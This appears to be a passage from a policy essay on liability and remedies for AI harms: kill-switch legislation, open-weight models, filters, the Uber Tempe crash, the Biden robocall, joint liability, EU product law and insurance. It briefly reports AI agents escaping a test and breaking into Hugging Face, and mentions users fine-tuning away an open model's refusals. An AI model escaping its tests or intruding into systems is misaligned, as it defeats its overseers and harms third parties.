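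Klaassen and Frazier (2026) criticise lawmakers for not making clear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when (*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*). The Lieu bill is clear about who decides, but much less clear about when a shutdown could be ordered. Its definition of loss of control covers an AI system that pursues any goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that includes a shop's chatbot that keeps offering customers a discount nobody authorised. The proportionality requirement would prevent a shutdown in that case, but the company would still have to report the incident.

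Under another, under-discussed clause, the Secretary's order could require a company to suspend users the Secretary considers a risk, including a risk of breaking the company's terms of service. Breaches of terms of service caused much of the trouble with the CFAA, and this clause would let an official cut people off for breaches they had not yet committed. Congress could limit it to the risk of a serious incident.

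The bill would probably not have covered the intrusion that prompted it. It excludes anything that happens during "structured testing", and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. Lawyers could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. But it does not define the other kinds, and the prototype that led the attack was never offered to customers. The exemption should end as soon as a system escapes the test.

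Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before its term ends in early January. His election as House Democratic caucus chair on 18 November may help, but the bill was still in committee at the end of the month. The Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions could make American AI less competitive, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

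### Models that anyone can download

No kill switch works on a model that people run on their own machines. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, for anyone to download. Users can then remove the model's refusals with a little extra training, run it without any filter and leave no record with the developer. *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) quotes Lieu conceding that the bill does not cover these open-weight models.

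A developer also can't recall a model once people have downloaded copies. In 2023 researchers at Stanford found links to more than 1,000 pictures of child sexual abuse in a public dataset that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model. Runway, which had released the model, removed it from Hugging Face's website in 2024, but copies remain online. Removing a model from a major site still stops many casual users, who don't know where else to look.

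Developers can do more before release. Leaving harmful material out of the training data can be ten times more effective at preventing later misuse than adding defences after training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, although the model may also lose some useful abilities. An image model that has seen no nudity is harder to turn into a nudify app. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found that developers of open-weight models seldom report measures against tampering, so outsiders can't tell how many take them.

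Technical limits work better against some harms than others. Making a fake nude takes only a modest image model, and capable ones are already free, so sexual deepfakes will remain possible whatever the big companies do. For hacking and weapons, limits on the best closed models still gain time. In early 2026 the best open models were less than a year behind. That gap is long enough for software companies to fix some of the flaws a new model can find, if they get access to it first.

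A ban on publishing weights would also hurt universities and small companies, which use open models to do research they could not otherwise afford, to serve languages that large companies neglect, and to keep patients' data on their own computers. The case for restricting a release therefore depends on how dangerous the model is. Once a dangerous model is public, legal remedies have to focus on the people who misuse it and on whether the developer was careless to release it.

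### What the victim and the public do not get

A company can remove a picture or block an answer without any court finding that someone did wrong. ChatGPT falsely linked the law professor Jonathan Turley to a sexual harassment scandal. His name was later blocked, but he said OpenAI never contacted him, and he got no explanation or public correction. A filter installed today also would not compensate Wolf River Electric for the contracts it says it lost in 2024.

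Private fixes also leave the public with little information. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor whose name was blocked too, had not complained and did not know why it was on the list. The Kill Switch Act would only partly help. It would require a report to Congress after an emergency order, but it would exempt what companies tell the department from freedom-of-information requests. Victims who need evidence for a lawsuit would still have to ask a court for it.

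Companies also control a great deal of lawful speech through their filters. If a statute banned ChatGPT from discussing a law professor, he could challenge it in court, but a user has no similar right against OpenAI's filter. The US First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, and may protect a company's choice of what to block. Users can switch to another chatbot, which helps a little. Companies could do more by telling users when a filter has stopped an answer and offering an appeal to a person, especially before closing an account.

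Without liability, a company has a weak reason to buy safeguards. Suppose an image service costs $200 million a year to run. A filter that added 23.7 per cent to that, as Anthropic's first version did, would cost $47 million a year, and one that added 1 per cent would cost $2 million. If either filter saved the company $5 million a year in expected damages, the company would install only the cheaper one. If it never had to pay damages, it would install neither unless it feared for its reputation, even though the harm to the people in the pictures would be the same.

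In *Disrupting the Deepfake Pipeline in Europe*, Tsalidis (2024) argued that Europe should not leave the companies behind deepfake tools to regulate themselves. She proposed using a new EU directive on violence against women to hold them criminally liable for helping users commit the crimes it covers. Her argument is strong for tools that advertise fake nudes. For a general image model, product liability would give the company a similar incentive without requiring proof that it meant to help.

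Liability can also produce bad filters. The block on Hood's name, which followed a threat to sue, shows that a company under legal pressure may choose whatever is cheapest for itself. A court should ask how much lawful use a safeguard blocks before accepting it as reasonable care.

### The case for preventing harm first

The best reply to these objections is that technical remedies can prevent the harm, leaving no victim to compensate. If an app refuses to make a fake nude of a 14-year-old boy's classmate and he gives up, she doesn't have to get the image removed from the internet, and he avoids a criminal record. People who disagree about whether deepfake makers should go to prison can both want that result.

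The reply assumes that people give up, and car theft provides some evidence that they do. From 1998, the EU required all new cars to have engine immobilisers, which stop a car from starting without the right key. The economists Jan van Ours and Ben Vollaard estimated that uniform use of the device cut car theft in the Netherlands by 40 per cent or more, even after allowing for thieves who switched to cars without it. Car theft was already a crime, but many thieves stopped when it became difficult.

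A schoolboy with a phone is probably easier to deter than a car thief, because he has no money at stake. James Strahler would have been much harder to stop, because he could have switched to another tool. This kind of switching may also last longer with AI models than with cars, because old cars are eventually scrapped, while a downloaded model never wears out.

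## Who ends up bearing the cost?

When prevention fails, the party with money usually bears the loss, even if someone else was more to blame. If a statute or contract protects that party, the victim bears the loss instead. A death in Arizona and a fake phone call in New Hampshire each led to several remedies at once, and in both cases the people who were blamed were not the ones who paid.

### The driver in Tempe

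On 18 March 2018 a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. Video from inside the car shows her looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact.

The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed it not to make an emergency stop once a crash was unavoidable, and had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it. The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety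 culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk among the contributing causes.

Only Vasquez faced prosecution. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB finished its report, a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge gave her three years' supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona tests soon after the crash (Fortune, 2019).

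A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applies the term to a human operator who absorbs the blame for a failure over which she had limited control, and so protects the technology. One of her main examples is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. Newspapers blamed the plant's operators, but the control room had no direct gauge for the water level they misjudged.

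Vasquez fits the idea only partly. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so she had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. But the NTSB also called her inattention a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that seldom needs help, and found that Uber had not guarded against it. Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had not put a second employee in the car, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

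Elish was writing about public blame, not legal liability, but criminal law can also push blame toward the operator. Evidence of a guilty mind is easiest to find against the person on camera. Proving that a particular manager at Uber knew enough about the braking decision to be guilty of a crime is much harder. The settlement gave Herzberg's family a remedy without that proof. Other pedestrians benefited more from a technical change Uber made after the crash, which kept the Volvo's emergency braking available while Uber's own software was driving.

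### The caller in New Hampshire

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, telling them to "save" their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script, and a magician in New Orleans had produced the recording for $150 with software from ElevenLabs. The calls displayed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was campaigning for Biden and knew nothing about them.

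Kramer admitted arranging the calls. He faced 11 felony counts of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, each carrying up to a year (Nashua Telegraph, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, 2025). He argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary, which the national party had not approved, was only a straw poll. In June 2025 the jury acquitted him on every count.

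The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, had already fined Kramer. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) counted 9,581 calls and verified 3,000 of them. It set the penalty at $1,000 per verified call and doubled it because the conduct was so bad, for a total of $6 million. The violation was displaying a false number with intent to defraud or cause harm, so it would have been the same if Kramer had hired a human impressionist. A 2009 caller identification rule therefore applied to calls that used a cloned voice without being amended.

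Kramer said he would not pay. He may never have to, because of a Supreme Court decision in June 2026 about fines on mobile phone companies. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that an FCC fine binds nobody until the Justice Department sues and persuades a jury, which need not accept any of the FCC's findings. The department has five years from the date of the order to sue, which gives it until September 2029 in Kramer's case. No interest builds up in the meantime.

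The League of Women Voters and three voters also sued Kramer. An acquittal does not block a civil claim, because the standard of proof is lower. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), a magistrate judge calculated damages of $7,500 for each voter. The judge added $500 under federal telephone law to $1,000 under each of two state election laws, then tripled the total because Kramer had acted knowingly. None of the three had been fooled and all had voted, so without fixed sums in the statutes they would have struggled to prove any loss. In November 2025 the court ordered Kramer to pay and banned him from doing it again. He told reporters that he would not pay this either, because he had "already" been acquitted (Insurance Journal, 2025).

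Lingo Telecom, which carried many of the calls, was the party known to have agreed to a substantial payment. The FCC had accused it of failing in its duty to vouch accurately for callers' numbers and proposed a $2 million penalty. Lingo settled for $1 million and promised to check its customers more carefully. The money was a civil penalty owed to the government, and it did not compensate the League, which had spent staff time correcting the message, or the former party chair, who had spent an evening and the whole next day doing the same. The League and the voters did settle with Lingo and the two firms that placed the calls, according to their lawyers at Free Speech For People.

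In Arizona, a company that could afford to pay compensated the family, and an individual got a criminal record. In New Hampshire, Kramer, who planned the fake call, has so far neither paid nor gone to prison, but Lingo, the carrier that carelessly helped him, has paid a penalty. Lingo's penalty probably did more than Kramer's to prevent future fake calls, because a carrier handles many callers and can refuse suspicious ones.

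### Dividing a $10 million loss

Suppose a small firm (the deployer) builds a product on a developer's AI model. A customer misuses the product and does $10 million of harm to a stranger. A jury puts 50 per cent of the fault on the customer, 20 per cent on the deployer and 30 per cent on the developer. The customer has $20,000, the deployer has $1 million of insurance and no other assets, and the developer is rich.

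Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. The customer owes $5 million and pays $20,000, the deployer owes $2 million and pays $1 million, and the developer pays its $3 million in full. The victim receives $4.02 million.

Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole sum from any defendant responsible for the harm. The developer therefore pays the $8.98 million that the other defendants cannot pay. It can sue them afterwards for their shares, a right called contribution, but they have nothing left. If a statute shields the developer, the victim receives only $1.02 million.

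| Rule | Developer pays | Victim receives | Victim receives if the deployer's insurer excludes AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays only its share | $3 million | $4.02 million | $3.02 million |
| Developer covers what the others cannot | $8.98 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Developer is shielded | Nothing | $1.02 million | $20,000 |

American states disagree about which rule to use, and many have adopted compromises. In Texas a defendant generally has to cover the other defendants' shares only if it bears more than half the fault, so this developer would pay $3 million. In Illinois the threshold is 25 per cent, so it would pay $8.98 million. A developer in Illinois would therefore have good reason to spend heavily on persuading the jury that its share was below 25 per cent.

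In August 2025, a Miami jury divided the blame for a fatal crash between a driver and Tesla. The driver had been reaching for his dropped phone while his Tesla was steering itself, and the car killed a young woman and badly injured her boyfriend. The jury put 67 per cent of the fault on the driver, who had settled separately, and 33 per cent on Tesla. Because Florida has largely abolished joint liability, Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. The civil jury could find both the driver and the manufacturer at fault, whereas in Tempe the criminal process ended with a case against the driver alone.

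The rule also affects who takes precautions. Suppose the developer could prevent the $10 million harm with a safeguard costing $5 million. It will buy the safeguard if it expects to pay $8.98 million for the harm, but not if it expects to pay $3 million. But perhaps the deployer could prevent the harm for $100,000 by checking who its customers are. Joint liability does not make the deployer more careful, since it loses everything either way, but it gives the developer a reason to insist on the check and ask for proof of insurance before supplying the model.

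### Opposite rules for the same disaster

Those figures assume that the victim can prove the developer's 30 per cent share. If the evidence is in the developer's internal test reports and she never obtains them, she collects $1.02 million, the same as if the developer had a shield. The difficulty of getting such evidence is one of the main arguments for strict liability, which removes the need to prove carelessness. Joint liability is a separate question of how much a liable developer owes when the others cannot pay.

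The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the model bill *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* in July 2026. It would make a developer strictly liable if its frontier model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, whether in one event or over any 12 months. All the frontier developers involved would be jointly and severally liable, and could then divide the cost among themselves according to how much each contributed to the harm.

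Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February as SB 3444, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. The developer would also have to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a report on its tests. SB 3444 is separate from SB 315, the audit law that Illinois enacted in July.

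The shield in SB 3444 covers harms on about the same scale as the institute's bill: the death or serious injury of 100 people, or $1 billion of property damage. The harm must also come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. Commentators on the Hugging Face affair imagined a human in the AI's place to show how serious the conduct was. SB 3444 uses the same comparison to help define the harms for which a careless developer would owe nothing.

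If the loss in the worked example were $1 billion and the shield applied, the victims would receive the same $1.02 million, or about a tenth of a cent for each dollar lost. The condition for the shield is also easy to meet, because the developer writes its own protocol and the bill lists the topics it must cover without saying how good the measures must be. A developer that carefully followed a weak protocol would still be protected. California and New York already require similar documents without giving this protection, which weakens the best argument for the shield, that it gives developers a reason to publish protocols when they might otherwise publish nothing.

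The institute's bill has weaknesses too. It exempts deployers, users and universities from strict liability, which makes sense for a hospital that bought a model it could not inspect. But victims of a deployer that switched off the safeguards would have to rely on ordinary negligence law, which the bill leaves in place. The bill also makes a developer that publishes its model's weights responsible for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years, although the developer can no longer correct the copies. Some developers would probably stop publishing their largest models, which may be the purpose but would also reduce the lawful uses of open models.

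The larger gap is that a developer worth $5 billion cannot pay for a $50 billion disaster, however strict the liability rule is, and the institute's summary does not mention compulsory insurance. Nuclear power offers a model, since American reactor operators have had to carry insurance since 1957 in return for a limit on their liability. Each now has about $500 million of cover, and after a serious accident all of them would have to pay into a common pool. Together the insurance and the pool come to roughly $16 billion. Frontier developers are few enough to run a similar pool, which would give each a financial reason to worry about its rivals' safety. The drawback of the nuclear system is that the public depends on Congress to act if damages exceed the limit.

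### The European rule

The European Union applies strict liability to defective products, with no special threshold for catastrophes. Its revised product liability directive, which EU countries must apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software and AI systems as products. An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the harm.

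The directive helps a claimant get evidence. A court can order the company to disclose what it holds, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. A parent who suspected a chatbot of encouraging a child's self-harm could begin a claim without a copy of the training records.

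Where several businesses are liable for the same damage, each owes the full amount. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, so a model developer may be liable for damage caused by an app built on its model. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or, in some cases, the warehouse company or online marketplace. None of these businesses can use a contract to limit what it owes the victim.

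The directive protects only individuals, and it covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It would not compensate a company that lost contracts over a false AI summary or a job applicant rejected by a biased tool. The European Commission proposed a companion law to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025. Developers who publish free software outside any business are exempt, so someone harmed by an app built on such a model has to sue whoever built the app.

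### Contracts that move the loss

Companies can agree in advance to shift losses between themselves through an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses. If the deployer in the example had indemnified the developer, the developer could demand back the $8.98 million it paid the victim, but it would recover nothing because the deployer is broke. If the deployer were a hospital group with $50 million instead of a small firm, it would end up paying $9.98 million, almost the entire loss, despite having only 20 per cent of the fault.

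Some developers also indemnify their customers. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have promised business customers to cover certain copyright claims over their models' output, because large customers were reluctant to buy without that promise. Who bears the cost therefore depends a good deal on bargaining power. The Future of Life Institute proposes voiding any contract that forces another party to indemnify a frontier developer. This would protect small firms that have to accept standard terms, but it could also stop a bank from accepting a risk it understands in return for a lower price. A better rule might apply only to customers below a certain size.

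A company can also limit what it owes its own users. OpenAI's consumer terms have capped its total liability at $100 or what the user paid in the previous year, whichever is more. Courts will not always enforce such a cap, especially after a physical injury, and it does not bind people who have no contract with the company, such as Herzberg in the Uber case or the New Hampshire voters in the Lingo case.

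Arbitration clauses matter most when many people each lose a small amount. The clauses usually ban class actions, and since 2011 the Supreme Court has generally required courts to enforce these bans. If an AI billing agent overcharges a million customers by $20 each, the company has taken $20 million, but hardly anyone will bring a case alone over $20. Lawyers can partly get around the ban by filing thousands of individual claims at once. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with about 5,000 couriers, which meant roughly $9.5 million in fees before any hearing. This tactic may work less well for $20 overcharges, because the couriers' claims were probably worth more and lawyers have to find the claimants first.

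### Insurers step back

Insurance is often the only money a small deployer has to pay a claim, and insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. Two months earlier, the *Financial Times* had reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer their own exclusions, one of which applied to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its wording at that stage.

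The insurers' reluctance is rational. Restaurant fires are mostly unrelated to one another, so premiums from thousands of restaurants can pay for a few fires. But if thousands of businesses rely on the same model, one fault could harm customers of all of them on the same day. Insurers also have few past claims to base prices on.

An insurance exclusion shifts the cost of the harm without reducing it. In the worked example, the victim receives $1 million less if each defendant pays only its share, while under joint liability the developer pays $1 million more. If a shield also applied, the victim would receive only the customer's $20,000. Even without an exclusion, some policies pay the deployer's legal fees out of the same limit as damages, so a defence costing $400,000 would leave the victim $600,000 of the $1 million.

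Specialist insurers have started to sell separate cover for AI errors, including a policy that the Canadian start-up Armilla launched through Lloyd's of London in 2025. These insurers typically test a system before insuring it, which gives the deployer an incentive to fix obvious faults. But careful firms are the most likely to buy this cover, and a careless firm with no assets has little to protect.

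### The employer or the vendor

Discrimination law raises the same problem when a company buys an AI tool to make decisions about people. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through websites that used software from Workday, and every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

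American employers are generally responsible for a biased selection test even if a vendor designed it. This does little to help an applicant who sees only a rejection. If 100 employers each rejected him once, no single rejection would prove bias, and suing them all would be impractical. Only the vendor handled all the applications.

Workday argued that it was neither an employer nor an employment agency, and that its customers make the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin agreed that it was not an employment agency but let the case continue on the theory that it was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to its software the task of rejecting some candidates and recommending others. She distinguished this from a spreadsheet that an employer sets to filter applicants by age, where the software maker takes no part in the choice. Without liability for agents, she reasoned,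 an employer could delegate the decision and nobody would be liable for deliberate discrimination in the tool.

In May 2025 the judge allowed the age claim against Workday to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over, who could choose to join. Workday had told the court that the software its customers used had rejected 1.1 billion applications during the period covered by the claim, so the group could be very large. These rulings concerned who could sue and be sued, and did not find that the tools discriminated.

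The agency approach seems right for a vendor whose software ranks people by criteria the vendor designed. If an employer adds its own rule, such as excluding anyone who graduated before 1995, the employer should bear the cost. An indemnity clause between the two could still shift that cost. An employer that had indemnified its vendor might pay for a bias it could not test for, and a vendor that had indemnified its customers would pay for rules it had never seen. Applicants are better off if they can sue both the employer and the vendor.

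### Should developers pay for everyone else?

Developers have a serious argument against covering other people's shares. The developer in the example was 30 per cent at fault but would pay almost 90 per cent of the loss, mainly because it was the only defendant with money. It did not choose the customer and may not have known he existed. A general-purpose model also has so many uses that no developer can foresee every way of abusing it.

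Full liability can also cost the public more than it saves. Suppose a developer has ten million users who each pay $1 a year for a service worth $20 to them, and two $10 million accidents like this one happen every year. If the developer pays only its own share, the accidents cost it $6 million and it stays in business. If it has to cover the others, the accidents cost it almost $18 million, more than its $10 million revenue. Closing the service would prevent $20 million of harm a year but destroy $200 million of benefits.

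The developer would not have to close, because it could raise the price to $2 and users who value the service at $20 would still buy it. Those users, who benefit from the service, would then pay about $1.80 each to cover the harm, instead of two victims losing nearly $6 million each. The fairness argument is no stronger, because limiting the developer to its own share makes a blameless victim bear about 60 per cent of the loss.

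That reply is weaker when the developer cannot raise its price. A developer that publishes a free model has no customers to charge, and a firm that competes with free or foreign models may lose users if it charges more. Joint liability also doesn't help the victim if the developer is poor. If this developer had only $3 million, she would receive $4.02 million under either rule, but the firm would be bankrupt.

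The case for joint liability is therefore strongest against a solvent developer that a court has found careless and that could have required better precautions from the firms it supplied. Requiring deployers to carry a minimum level of insurance would spread the burden more evenly. If the deployer in the example had to carry $5 million of cover and was also liable for the whole loss, the developer would pay $4.98 million instead of $8.98 million. The deployer's insurer would then have $5 million at stake and a reason to ask who the customers were before selling the policy.
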